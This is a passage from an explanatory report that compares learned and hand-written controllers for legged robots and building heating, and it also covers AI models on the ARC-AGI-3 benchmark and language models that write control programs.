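Results for walking robots are also mixed, even though engineers can describe a robot's body with equations much more precisely than they can describe the internet, which should favor hand-written models. Model predictive control (MPC) has done better where a robot must place its feet exactly, while neural policies have mostly done better where the ground or a push disrupts the planned motion. Control errors matter less in buildings because a room takes hours to cool, so there is time to correct them with a simple rule.

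### What a model of walking leaves out

A detailed model of a robot with a dozen motors takes a long time to optimise, so designers simplify it. Kang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *RL + Model-based Control*, treat a four-legged robot as a pendulum balanced on its feet. Its horizontal acceleration is

a = (x − p) · (g + c) / z

where x is the position of the robot's centre of mass, z is the height of that centre, c is its vertical acceleration and g is gravity. The centre of pressure, p, is the average point at which the feet push on the ground.

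Suppose the centre of mass is 0.32 metres up and c is zero. If a front foot lands late, the hind feet carry the weight alone, and p may be 5 cm further back than planned. The body then accelerates forwards by an extra 0.05 · 9.81 / 0.32 = 1.5 m/s². After a tenth of a second it is moving 0.15 m/s faster than planned.

The formula also has no term for the body's rotation. In simulation, a robot using an MPC controller built on the formula fell when Kang and colleagues commanded fast bounding or galloping, because those gaits require the body to tip up and down.

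Another common model treats the robot as a single rigid body, which includes rotation but ignores how the legs shift the weight. Grandia, Jenelten and colleagues (2022) measured the resulting error on ANYmal, a four-legged robot, in *Perceptive Locomotion through Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*. When the body tilts by 30 degrees, the model misplaces the centre of mass by 2.6 cm, which has the same effect as an unmodelled load of 3.6 kg at the tip of the robot. With this model, the simulated robot almost tipped over while climbing a 35 cm box. It did not come close to tipping with the researchers' own model, which includes the positions of the legs.

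Even a good model of the body needs assumptions about the ground. *DTC* (Jenelten, He and colleagues, 2023) lists the assumptions that cause most of the trouble: the robot estimates its own state perfectly, nothing blocks its cameras, the controller has correct information about which feet are touching the ground, no foot slips, and the robot carries out its plan exactly. Engineers add hand-written rules for the cases where these assumptions fail.

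### Reacting to an unexpected step

Grandia and colleagues' model predictive controller (MPC) plans one second ahead and replans 100 times a second. If a foot hasn't landed on time, a rule lowers it until it touches the ground, and the next plan assumes that contact will happen soon. If a foot lands slightly early, the MPC replans from the new contact. The researchers tested both reactions in simulation by making the robot's map of the ground 10 cm too high and then 5 cm too low. But the stepping pattern is fixed, so a strong push towards a foot that is about to lift can still make the controller fail.

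A neural policy turns readings such as the joint angles, the tilt of the body and its own last action into new target angles for the joints, typically about 50 times a second, without making such a plan. When a foot hits a stair, the joint angles stop matching their targets, and the policy responds in ways that earned reward in similar situations in training. Jenelten and colleagues switched off ANYmal's depth sensors and sent it up and down stairs with 18 cm steps. When a foot bumped into a step, the policy lifted it higher, and the robot got over the stairs in every trial.

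Reflexes like this help after a step has gone wrong, but to cross a gap, the robot has to choose a good foothold before it gets there.

### When the ground contradicts the model

In another experiment, Jenelten and colleagues put a gap in a flat floor and hid it from ANYmal's map. With a model-based planner, the robot stepped into the gap and fell, because the scripted recovery rules couldn't handle such a large error. Grandia and colleagues' model predictive controller did no better. A hybrid controller, which used the first planner but left leg movement to a neural policy, got the robot across. Each controller gave consistent results over five runs. The neural policy had trained with simulated map errors, so the hidden gap broke an assumption of the planners but wasn't far outside the policy's operating range.

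Kang and colleagues also tested a neural policy on rough ground. The policy learned to imitate plans made with the pendulum model, but it practised in a full physics simulation, where it could learn what the model leaves out. They compared it with a model predictive control (MPC) controller that used the same pendulum model, adjusted for the height of the ground. The robot had to cross 5 metres of small square blocks of random height within 10 seconds, without its body hitting the ground. In 20 runs for each combination of block size and height, the policy succeeded far more often than the MPC controller.

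But the policy had trained on ground of this type, with blocks up to 15 cm high. The experiment therefore shows that training can make up for a poor model, but it doesn't test whether the policy works on unfamiliar ground.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Natural and Robust Hexapod Locomotion over Complex Terrains via Motion Priors*, pushed a simulated six-legged robot on flat ground by suddenly changing its sideways speed. The table shows the largest change each controller withstood without the robot falling.

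| Controller | Largest sideways change (m/s) |
|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues' neural policy | 0.803 |
| RMA (learned) | 0.738 |
| Concurrent (learned) | 0.463 |
| Baseline (learned) | 0.201 |
| MPC | 0.112 |

All four learned controllers for the hexapod beat the MPC, and the best withstood a change seven times as large. It also withstood a change four times as large as the worst learned controller did, so the training method mattered a great deal. Kang and colleagues got a different result with a four-legged robot trotting on the spot. Their policy and their MPC withstood similar pushing forces, even though the policy had trained with random pushes. The hexapod result may therefore be due as much to that particular MPC as to MPC in general.

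### When the ground is unlike the training ground

Grandia and colleagues ran their model predictive controller (MPC) and a well-known learned controller for ANYmal on the same simulated obstacle course. The MPC completed the course. The learned controller crossed the rough ground at both ends, but it fell between the stepping stones in the middle when it started from one side, and off a narrow passage when it started from the other. It had not trained specifically on stepping stones, and the comparison is a video demonstration without success rates.

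The MPC could cross the stones because its designers had included a general way to describe footholds. Software divides the map into cells 4 cm wide and rejects those that are too steep or too rough. It then groups the remaining cells into flat areas and assigns each foot a region where the optimiser must place it. The same procedure works for stones, stairs and ramps, and the researchers used the same settings in all their experiments. On the real robot, it also worked on wooden blocks 20 cm wide, with 20 cm height differences between levels.

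Jenelten and colleagues later found that the same learned controller couldn't get the real ANYmal across a 10 cm gap, although a slightly longer step would have been enough. It also failed to use a beam that connected two boxes.

More training on such ground may not solve the problem. When footholds are rare, a robot that tries random movements nearly always falls, so it gets very little reward to learn from. *Learning feasible transitions for efficient contact planning* (2024) describes an attempt to train a four-legged robot on stepping stones with an existing reinforcement learning method. Training didn't succeed on stones smaller than 12 cm, and the policy couldn't cross stones smaller than those it had trained on. On the smallest stones, a method that plans contacts succeeded about five times as often.

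### Adding a learned part to a planner

The hybrid that crossed the hidden gap also did well on sparse footholds. Its planner computes a target position for each foot, and its neural policy is trained to step on those targets while keeping the robot upright. It crossed the 10 cm gap in all ten attempts and a row of four 60 cm gaps in all four attempts. It also stayed upright in five trials on an obstacle course with a wet whiteboard, soft foam and a rolling cart, although it had not been trained on moving or deforming obstacles.

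Jenelten and colleagues also replaced the planner without retraining the policy, which had taken two weeks to train with more than 4,000 simulated robots. With Grandia and colleagues' MPC choosing the footholds, ANYmal climbed a 48 cm box, up from about 40 cm before. This worked because the policy receives only a few parts of the plan, such as the footholds and their timing, and these look much the same whichever planner produced them.

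Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Residual MPC*, instead add the output of a neural network directly to the commands of an MPC controller. The torque (turning force) at each leg joint of their humanoid robot is

torque = MPC torque + 0.1 · network torque

The small factor keeps the robot's behaviour close to the MPC's at the start of training. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the network while the MPC stays fixed.

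The network trained only on flat ground, but in simulation the combined controller walked over rough ground and sloping blocks. The MPC alone failed almost immediately because it assumed the wrong ground height. The robot's feet sometimes caught on the edges of the blocks, which the researchers fixed by changing one number in the MPC so that the feet rose 15 cm at each step instead of 7.5 cm. The network worked with the new setting without retraining, so the combined controller was still easy to repair in some of the ways hand-written code is.

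The corrections also indicate where the model was wrong. The network contributed most just before a foot was due to land, when its torques almost directly opposed those of the MPC. This MPC requires the heel and toe to land together on a strict schedule, but the combined controller put them down separately.

This is better evidence of transfer to new ground than Kang and colleagues' test, but the MPC was a weak baseline. It had no camera, no contact sensors and apparently none of the early- and late-landing rules that Grandia and colleagues used. Jeon and colleagues also report no success rates for the uneven ground. They limited their tests on the real robot to walking forwards, walking sideways and turning, to avoid damaging it.

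Other researchers let the learned part change the model or the steps. In *RL-augmented Adaptive Model Predictive Control for Bipedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2025), a learned policy adjusts the MPC's model, the stepping rate and the path of the swinging foot, which made a simulated two-legged robot more robust on slippery ground, stairs and stepping stones. An MPC can also adjust itself. In *Adaptive Legged Locomotion via Online Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2025), it learns a model of disturbances while the robot walks. Neural policies can adapt too, usually after training on robots and ground with randomly varied properties.

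### Why heating is more forgiving

A simple model of a heated room is

C · (rate of temperature change) = (outdoor temperature − indoor temperature) / R + heating power

where C is the heat needed to warm the room by one degree and R measures how well the walls insulate. Suppose R is 5°C per kilowatt (kW) and C is 4 kilowatt-hours per degree. At 20°C inside and 0°C outside, the room loses 4 kW. A controller that wrongly leaves the heating off for 15 minutes costs the occupants only about a quarter of a degree, whereas a walking robot can fall in a fraction of a second.

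If the owner then doubles the insulation, holding 20°C takes 2 kW instead of 4. A thermostat that switches the heating on below 20°C still works, because its rule doesn't use R. An MPC with the old R would plan for too much heat, although each new temperature reading would limit the error.

This may be one reason why simple controllers remain the norm. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026), a review, reports that PID controllers (the type that worked the accelerator in the racing program) are still the most widely used for operating equipment such as valves and fans, the lowest level of control. Above them, rules or MPC traditionally choose the target temperatures. According to the review, reinforcement learning could tune the PID controllers, replace them, work with MPC, or choose the target temperatures and schedules.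 A building can combine several of these roles, so it can use learned and hand-written controllers for different jobs.

### Moving a learned controller to another climate

*An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control* (Manjavacas, Campoy-Nieves and colleagues, 2024) compared three reinforcement learning methods with simple rules in two simulated buildings, an office and a data centre. Every 15 minutes, the controller chose the temperatures at which heating and cooling should start. The score penalised electricity use and temperatures outside the comfort range, with equal weight.

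In the office, the rules scored best in all three climates tested: hot and dry, mixed and humid, and cool and coastal. They set one pair of temperatures for June to September and another for the rest of the year. The best-scoring learned controller, trained with a method called SAC, used less power but had trouble when the comfort range changed for the summer. In the mixed climate, the temperature fell as much as 2.4°C below the range.

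In the data centre, a controller trained with a method called TD3 beat the rules in all three climates. It saved power by letting the temperature rise close to the upper limit, and in the hot climate it often went over, though by less than 0.7°C. An operator who cares more about the temperature limit than about power might still prefer the rules. Manjavacas and colleagues suggest that learned controllers can improve more on rules in complex buildings, where good rules are harder to write. That is plausible, but two buildings are too few to establish it.

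They then ran each SAC-trained office controller in the other two climates without further training. The table gives the average reward per step; values closer to zero are better.

| Tested in | Trained in cool climate | Trained in mixed climate | Trained in hot climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool climate | −0.226 | −0.251 | −0.258 |
| Mixed climate | −0.361 | −0.344 | −0.366 |
| Hot climate | −0.482 | −0.460 | −0.454 |

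In each climate, the controller trained there did best. The others' penalties were 1% to 14% larger, a small loss compared with the collapses in Atari games. Penalties can't be compared across rows, because some climates require more energy.

The same hand-written office rules ran unchanged in all three climates and outscored even the learned controllers trained specifically for each climate. Their advantage came from well-chosen temperatures for a simple building. The study didn't repeat the transfer test in the data centre, where the rules were weaker.

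Training a controller in several climates should help it cope with a change of climate, but the order of training matters. Manjavacas and colleagues trained one controller in a cool climate, then a mixed one, then a hot one. In the cool and mixed climates, it performed worse than every controller trained in a single climate, including those trained in a different climate from the one being tested. It did relatively well only in the hot climate. When they reversed the order, the controller did better in the cool climate and worse in the other two. This is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a network learned earlier. They suggest mixing weather from all the climates throughout training, but they didn't test this.

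### When a learned model is wrong

A learned controller can also include a model of its environment, and whether this helps depends on what changes. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Control of Space Heating*, Nagy, Kazmi and colleagues (2018) compared two learned controllers for a heat pump in a simulated house. One learned to predict the next indoor temperature and used the predictions to plan. The other learned the value of each action directly, without a model.

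Under normal conditions, the controller with the model did better. With a constant electricity price, it used 7.2% less energy than a simple rule, while the controller without a model used 6.4% less and an MPC with a perfect model used 8.8% less. It also adjusted quickly when the occupants changed the desired temperature, because its predictions were still correct and it only had to plan for a new goal. The controller without a model did poorly then, because the values it had learned were for the old goal.

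The result reversed when Nagy and colleagues switched on a backup rule that overrode the controller's commands whenever the house became too hot or too cold. The model-based controller never learned to predict the effect of the overrides, so it kept issuing wrong commands and left the backup rule to regulate the temperature. The controller without a model did better because it had no wrong predictions to rely on, and it learned to keep the house comfortable. However, a person writing an MPC for this house could have included the backup rule in its model.

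### A test in an occupied house

Most comparisons of heating controllers are done in simulation. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) found only 43 days of earlier published tests of reinforcement learning in homes. They ran a model predictive controller and a learned controller for a month each in an occupied house in Indiana. Both planned with a model of the house fitted to data, but the learned controller also learned what to optimise and kept adapting while it ran.

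After adjustment for the weather, the MPC cut the heat pump's energy use by 18.1% compared with a constant thermostat setting, and the learned controller cut it by 20.9%. The margins of error were far wider than the difference between the two savings. The MPC kept the occupants acceptably comfortable. The learned controller kept the house cooler, especially while it was first adapting, and the occupants reported discomfort three times under it.

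The study also gives a rare estimate of the labour needed to move each controller to another house. Mulayim and colleagues expect installing and testing the equipment to take about four days for either controller, and the control software to take about five more days for the MPC and two for the learned controller. These estimates come from one team after a single installation, and they don't account for the residents' discomfort while the learned controller adapts.

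## Can a learned controller be trained to adapt?

Most of the learned controllers described so far were trained under a narrow range of conditions and then used under different ones. Training can also prepare a controller for change, either by making it cautious enough to work under many conditions or by teaching it to identify the current conditions and respond to them.

The small system from the first section illustrates what each approach can achieve. The error x follows x′ = x + b·u, and the rule u = −k·x multiplies it by 1 − b·k at each step. Suppose b can be anything from 0.5 to 2, and the controller doesn't receive its value. A fixed k has to lie between 0 and 1, because a larger k makes the error grow when b = 2. In the worst case, the error shrinks fastest with k = 0.8, which multiplies it by 0.6 when b = 0.5 and by −0.6 when b = 2.

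A controller that infers b from its first step, like the self-adjusting one in the first section, can do better than one with a fixed k. If b is 2, it can switch from k = 0.8 to k = 1/b = 0.5 after that step, which brings the error to 0 on the second step. Keeping k at 0.8 would leave 0.36 of the original error.

### One cautious policy

The simplest method is domain randomisation. Before each simulated run, the computer draws new values for quantities such as mass and friction. The policy doesn't receive these values, and reinforcement learning adjusts its weights to increase the average reward over all the runs. This produces a single policy that has to work tolerably across the full range of values.

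Caution costs more as the range gets wider. In the small system, if b lies between b₁ and b₂, the best fixed k still leaves a fraction

(b₂ − b₁) / (b₂ + b₁)

of the error after each step in the worst case. For a range of 0.5 to 2 this is 0.6, but for 0.1 to 10 it is 0.98, so the controller would hardly do anything. A controller that infers b avoids this cost after its first step.

Training for a high average also differs from training for the worst case. If every b from 0.5 to 2 is equally likely, the k that minimises the average squared error after one step is about 0.71, which leaves 64% of the error at b = 0.5. EPOpt puts more weight on the worst cases by updating the policy only on the worst tenth of its runs. Training can also use an adversary to choose the conditions, like the one that varied the bandwidth in the congestion-control tests.

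In 2018 it was unclear whether such refinements helped. Packer and colleagues compared two plain algorithms, A2C and PPO, with versions that added either EPOpt or RL². RL² trains a recurrent network whose memory carries over from one run to the next, so it can learn to identify the environment. The table gives average success rates in per cent on six simulated tasks. The last column combines three tests under conditions outside those used in training.

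| Method | One fixed setting | Varied settings, same range in training and test | Outside the training conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78 | 77 | 64 |
| PPO | 78 | 71 | 48 |
| PPO with EPOpt | 85 | 85 | 59 |
| A2C with EPOpt | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| A2C with RL² | 46 | 46 | 34 |
| PPO with RL² | 22 | 30 | 21 |

Packer and colleagues concluded that the plain algorithms generalised better than the methods designed to generalise. That is a fair summary, but it isn't evidence against domain randomisation, because the plain algorithms that scored 77% and 71% in the middle column were trained on randomly varied settings. Variation alone was enough for familiar kinds of change. EPOpt also helped PPO, and nearly doubled its success on varied versions of the one-legged hopper.

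RL² scored low mostly because it failed to train at all, since it also did badly on a single fixed setting. It did well on one task, keeping a pendulum upright, where it succeeded in nearly 100% of runs within the training range and 82% outside it. Every method was limited to 15,000 runs per task, which is small by later standards. Also in 2018, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues found in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that to do well on new levels of the game CoinRun, agents needed far more training levels than earlier studies had used.

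### Inferring the hidden conditions

A policy that has to learn to walk and to identify its environment at the same time has a hard training problem. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, split it in two. Their method, rapid motor adaptation, was one of the learned controllers in the test that pushed a six-legged robot sideways. It trains in simulation in two phases:

1. A walking policy receives the robot's state, its last action and a summary of the hidden conditions. These conditions are 17 numbers that describe the load and its position, the strength of each motor, the friction and the height of the ground. One network compresses them into eight numbers, and reinforcement learning trains it together with the walking policy.
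2. A second network learns to estimate those eight numbers from the last half-second of states and actions. The simulator can supply the right answer at every moment, so this is ordinary supervised learning, with no rewards.

On the real robot, the second network's estimate replaces the information from the simulator. The network updates this estimate 10 times a second, while the walking policy chooses actions 100 times a second. The controller adjusts itself without changing its weights.

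In the second phase, the robot walks using the second network's estimates, which are poor at first, so the training data include stumbles and recoveries. This is also why DAgger trains a controller on the states it reaches itself.

Estimating a summary is also easier than estimating the conditions themselves. For example, a heavy robot with a strong motor and a light robot with a weak one can respond identically to every command. No record of their motion could distinguish them, but the controller doesn't need to, because the right action is the same for both.

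Kumar and colleagues tested the methods in simulation with slightly wider ranges of conditions than in training. The conditions also changed at random during each run, about once a second on average.

| Controller | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Walking policy that receives the true summary | 76.2% |
| Rapid motor adaptation | 73.5% |
| Domain randomisation | 62.4% |
| Network that estimates the conditions themselves | 56.5% |
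| Rapid motor adaptation with the second network switched off | 52.1% |

Adaptation closed about four fifths of the gap between domain randomisation and a policy with perfect information.

They also compared it with the manufacturer's hand-written controller, which uses model predictive control (MPC), on a real 12 kg quadruped called A1. With the MPC controller, the robot failed on uneven foam, started to sag under a load of about 8 kg, and fell under heavier loads. With the learned controller, it usually carried 12 kg, although the controller had trained with at most 6 kg. When adaptation was switched off, the robot rarely fell but stopped moving forward with loads above 8 kg.

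Each test had about five trials, and the manufacturer's controller wasn't necessarily the best available. But the results are good evidence that a learned controller can adapt well beyond its training range in at least one respect. The controller also got the robot down the stairs on a hiking trail in 70% of attempts, though its training included no stairs. The robot had no camera, and Kumar and colleagues note that sudden drops and obstructed legs sometimes made it fall.

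### A longer memory and many bodies

A controller can detect a slippery floor from half a second of motion, but it may need longer to find out what kind of robot it is running. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained one policy on about 100,000 computer-generated robots with two or four legs, some with wheels. One set of inputs and outputs covers the joints of all these robots, and each robot uses the ones it needs. The policy doesn't receive a description of the robot's body.

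LocoFormer can remember more than earlier walking policies. It uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with a memory of up to 896 time steps, or about 18 seconds. During training, the policy keeps its memory when a robot falls and starts again, and the reward counts all the attempts together. The policy therefore earns more reward if it learns something from a fall that helps in the next attempt. This is a practical way to address the problem of the unfamiliar door, where training in a single building never rewards a robot for trying to pull after a push has failed.

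The table gives results for ten commercial and research robots that were not in the training set, each tested in 1,000 simulated environments. The score is the distance covered towards a goal, where 1 is the best possible.

| Controller | Average over ten robots | TRON1 (two legs, no ankles) |
|---|---|---|
| LocoFormer, from the first moment | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| LocoFormer, after 5 seconds of practice | 0.98 | 0.96 |
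| Transformer with a short memory that receives the body's measurements | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| Recurrent network trained in the same way as LocoFormer | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Policy trained on the robot in question | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A long memory was more useful than a description of the body, at least for the robots here that were hardest to balance. The recurrent network's low score also helps explain the 2018 results, since RL² was built on a similar idea and also used a recurrent network. More varied training wasn't enough to make such a network work here, so the choice of network was probably an important part of the improvement.

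On real robots, the policy coped with damage that the researchers had left out of its training. When they locked one knee of a four-legged robot, it tipped forward, shifted its weight back and walked on three legs after two or three seconds. When they cut off the lower legs, it stepped on the spot for seven or eight seconds before it began to swing its thighs widely enough to move. A two-legged robot without working ankles fell on its first attempt and walked steadily on its third. When another robot's wheels locked, it began to walk, and it returned to rolling once they were free.

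These real-robot results are demonstrations without success rates, and none of the comparisons includes a hand-written controller. Training took about 500 times as much computing as training a policy for one robot, though this is little per robot because the training covered 100,000 of them. People still had to design the generator that produced the robots, and much of the knowledge an engineer would put into a controller went into deciding what should vary among them.

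### Conditions outside the sampled range

A learned estimate can go wrong when conditions fall outside the range sampled in training. Suppose a network has learned to estimate b in the small system from examples between 0.5 and 2, and never outputs more than 2. If b is 3, the controller sets k = 0.5 and multiplies the error by −0.5, so the error still shrinks. If b is above 4, the error grows. A real network's output outside its training range could be much worse than an estimate stuck at 2. An engineer's explicit division gives the right b at any value, provided the measurements are accurate.

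Yu, Liu and Turk (2018), in *Policy Transfer with Strategy Optimization*, point out that even if the network identifies the conditions correctly, the policy may not have learned a good action for them. They skip identification and search for behaviour that works. First they train a policy network that receives the hidden conditions as an input, much as in the first phase of rapid motor adaptation. Each setting of that input makes the network behave differently, so it contains a family of policies. A setting for low friction, for example, may produce a cautious walk.

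In the new environment, a search method draws several settings at random, runs the policy with each and measures the reward. It then draws the next batch from around the best ones and repeats. The setting it finds doesn't have to describe the new environment correctly. In one test, policies trained on a hopper with a rigid foot had to control one with a soft foot. No combination of masses and friction coefficients describes a soft foot exactly, but the search found a setting with which one of the policies kept the robot hopping. The cautious and adaptive policies tested for comparison fell.

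They also moved policies between two physics simulators that handle contact with the ground differently. For the hopper, the search succeeded where the other methods failed, even though those methods were trained further on the same amount of new data. The search used about 30,000 time steps in the new simulator, compared with the million they used to train a policy there from scratch. It worked only if the family was varied enough. All the methods failed to transfer when training had varied just two quantities, but the search succeeded when training had varied five.

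The search wasn't always the best choice. For a two-legged walker, a single cautious policy did about as well, probably because one running style suits many conditions. For the half-cheetah, a policy that identified its conditions matched the search.

A search also takes time, and conditions have to stay the same while it runs. In their simulated tests of rapid motor adaptation, Kumar and colleagues included a method that uses trial runs to search for the best summary. It succeeded only 41.7% of the time, less often than domain randomisation, because conditions kept changing before it could adapt. On a real robot, each poor candidate may also cause a fall. Kumar and colleagues argue that even three to five minutes of walking data may be impractical to collect on rocky ground, because a robot without a suitable policy would keep falling and damage itself. In their hardware tests, they stopped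 after two trials when a method failed badly.

### Training that continues after deployment

The most direct way to adapt a learned controller is to keep updating its weights. This is repair rather than self-adjustment, even when a computer does it on a schedule. Retraining can start from what the network has already learned. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, found that controllers for Atari games learned modified versions of the games with considerably less data if they reused features from the original game. Reuse worked best when the original training had discouraged the network from specialising too much.

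Buildings suit continued training because they change slowly. *A Relearning Approach to Reinforcement Learning for control of Smart Buildings* (Naug, Quiñones-Grueiro and Biswas, 2020) uses 20 months of records from a three-storey university building. The controller sets the temperature of the fresh air entering the building, changing it by at most 2°F every half hour. Each week, the computer updates a model of the building's energy use with recent records, then retrains the controller on that model.

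Over 31 weeks, they compared this controller with a copy that was never retrained. The table gives the average change in energy use relative to the building's existing hand-written rules.

| Controller | Cooling energy | Heating energy | Total saved per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained every week | −12.6% | −7.2% | 301 kBTU (88 kWh) |
| Never retrained | −12.8% | +54.9% | 30 kBTU (9 kWh) |

The fixed copy, last trained in warm weather, kept supplying cool air in autumn, so other units had to heat the rooms. For heating, the old hand-written rules carried over to the new season much better than the unrepaired learned controller. With weekly repair, the learned controller did better than the rules at both heating and cooling. These savings were calculated using the learned energy models, not measured by meters, and nobody had the chance to update the rules during the study.

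Retraining also lags behind changes in the environment. When the temperature dropped on 12 October, both learned controllers did badly, and the retrained one recovered only after its next update. Naug and colleagues assume that conditions change slowly enough for retraining to keep up. A heating system can tolerate a week's delay, but a robot that has just stepped on ice can't wait that long to adapt.

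New training can also overwrite old skills, as happened to the heating controller that trained in three climates one after another. To limit this, Naug and colleagues train on three months of records at a time and move this window forward by a week, so most of the data stay the same. They also retrain only the last layers of their energy models. This protects recent experience, but a three-month window ending in October contains no data from the previous winter.

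Their method avoids one danger of learning during use, because the controller does all its trial and error in the model and never tries random actions on the real building. Engineers can also check the new controller before they install it. But the controller depends on the model being right, and the model had little data on actions far from those in the old records. Naug and colleagues therefore discouraged the controller from taking such actions, and they accept that this may reduce the savings.

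### General models in unfamiliar games

All these methods prepare a controller for variations on a task that its designers have chosen. A general AI model can instead reason about an unfamiliar environment when it meets one. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a test of this ability that uses small turn-based games on a grid of 64×64 coloured cells. The player gets no explanation of the rules or the goal, and has up to five keys, an undo button and the option of clicking on a cell. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine the rules of earlier ones.

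ARC-AGI-3 scores players on how many actions they need, so a player who tries everything scores low. ARC Prize paid about 500 members of the public to play, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. People could solve every game, while the best AI models scored below 1% in March 2026. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for the two models.

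Scores rose quickly after that. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September 2026 on the standard set-up, where a model carries forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% on a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models, which also preserves their hidden reasoning from turn to turn and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *Results* lists a score of 100% in November 2026 for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. That run also used an adapted set-up, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

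Much of the difference comes from memory. On the adapted set-up, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning effort setting, well above its best score on the standard one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With the extra memory, that model solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official set-up. A system that has to discover how its environment works, as LocoFormer does, needs a record of what it has already tried.

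Not all models have this ability yet. ARC Prize lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 99% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 98%, but Inkling 2 Small at under 3%. Inkling 2 Small had scored 82% on an earlier ARC test made of static puzzles. Smaller systems built for the purpose can do well. Faisal reports that the winner of this year's ARC-AGI-3 competition scored 72.56% with an open-source system that runs offline.

These scores don't show that a finished controller's rule will work unchanged in a new environment, because GPT-6 Astra starts a game without a rule for it. It uses some of its actions to find out what the keys do and what counts as winning, writes a compact description of the game, and plans from that. Its weights stay fixed, as LocoFormer's do. But LocoFormer receives a commanded speed and only has to work out how to move, whereas a player of ARC-AGI-3 also has to work out the goal.

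On the adapted set-up, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median person who finished the level, and about half as many on average. Once a model had worked out the rules, it usually played about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even when they solved a game.

The games are much more forgiving than most environments where controllers work. They are deterministic, they pause until the player moves, and a mistake wastes only a few actions. GPT-6 Astra's run on the adapted set-up cost about $19,000. The walking policy on the A1 robot had to choose an action every hundredth of a second on a small onboard computer. A model that reasons as slowly as GPT-6 Astra couldn't react in time to catch a falling robot, though it could work out afterwards why the robot fell.

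It is also hard to tell how unfamiliar the games are. The foundation believes that leading models had seen a lot of material resembling its two earlier tests. For example, Gemini 3 Deep Think used those tests' colour numbering in its reasoning, although the prompt didn't mention it. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation keeps most of the scored games private and requires each one to differ from existing video games.

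A model can also turn what it has worked out into a controller that runs without the model. In a third set-up, ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra write and run code. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to navigate the maze. It then added programs for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols, and another that compared the predictions with what happened on the screen.

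## What changes when AI writes and repairs the code?

Once a language model has written a controller, the controller runs without the model. People can read and edit it much as they would hand-written code, but nobody has to spend hours writing it. AI-written programs might work unchanged in more environments than neural policies do. Or they might break just as often, but an AI system could repair them so easily that the failures would hardly matter.

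### How a language model produces a controller

The full procedure is a loop:

1. The language model receives a description of what the controller can observe and do, and writes a program with some of its constants left open.
2. A numerical optimiser tries many values for the constants and keeps those that earn the most reward.
3. The computer runs the finished program and records what happens.
4. The model reads the record and writes the next version.

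In the small system from the first section, the model would write the controller as u = −k·x and the optimiser would find k = 0.9. If a stronger motor then raised b from 1 to 2.5, the optimiser could lower k to about 0.39 without calling the model again. But if the sensor read one unit too high, no value of k would hold the true error at zero. The model would have to change the formula to u = −k·(x − 1), where x is now the sensor reading.

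*Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026) uses different parts of this loop for different tasks. For simulated walking robots, the model writes a list of 14 quantities, such as the body's tilt, its forward speed and a sine wave that can time the gait. Each motor command is a weighted sum of these quantities, and the optimiser finds the weights by changing them at random and moving towards changes that raise the reward. The model isn't given the results. It makes several independent proposals, and the best one is kept.

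One such program made the simulated half-cheetah run 213 metres in 1,000 steps. The program for the humanoid earned most of its reward by keeping it upright, and the humanoid finished slightly behind where it had started.

For Atari games, the model writes the whole program, constants included, and revises it after every game.

### Pong in seven calls

A small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote the Atari programs. It received a list of the objects on the screen with their positions and speeds, but no rules and no demonstration. One of its early Pong programs moved the paddle towards the ball's current height, always arrived late and scored −8. After reading the record of that game, the model changed the target to

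target = ball's height + 5 · (ball's vertical speed)

If the ball is at height 80 and moves 3 pixels per time step, the paddle now heads for 95. The model also made the paddle respond to misses of 4 pixels instead of 8. The next game ended at +18, out of a possible 21.

This took 7 model calls and 25,312 steps in the game. The strongest reinforcement-learning baseline, PPO, trained for 20 million steps and ended with a higher score. The programs beat this baseline in three of six games and lost in the other three. Ahmed and colleagues report the best single game in each run of 20, so the same programs would probably score somewhat lower in a fresh test.

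The Pong program chooses an action in 11.4 microseconds, compared with 76.5 microseconds for PPO's network and 1.29 seconds for a language model that picks every action itself. The program's time excludes finding the objects on the screen, because the program starts from a list of them.

Revisions often made the program worse. In 72% of the 360 games, the current program scored below the best one found earlier in the same run, so keeping the best version was essential.

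*Code Evolution for Control* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar approach on one task, landing a simulated spacecraft. An older model, GPT-4o, repeatedly rewrote a population of ten programs. With about 45 model calls, the best of three search methods succeeded in 40% of landings, while the other two succeeded in 22% and 16%. Only the best method gave the model feedback on how its programs had failed.

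With about 200 calls, that method produced a 59-line program that succeeded in 70% of landings, compared with 60% for PPO after a similar number of simulated steps. PPO had the higher average reward (214 against 144). The 70% comes from a single program. If the final test used ten landings, as the scoring during the search did, the program succeeded in only one more landing than PPO.

Newer models do much better. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), programs by GPT-6 Astra averaged 290 on a version of the task with continuous engine control, compared with 228 for PPO after 10 million steps. The paper also includes the most direct test of repair, described below.

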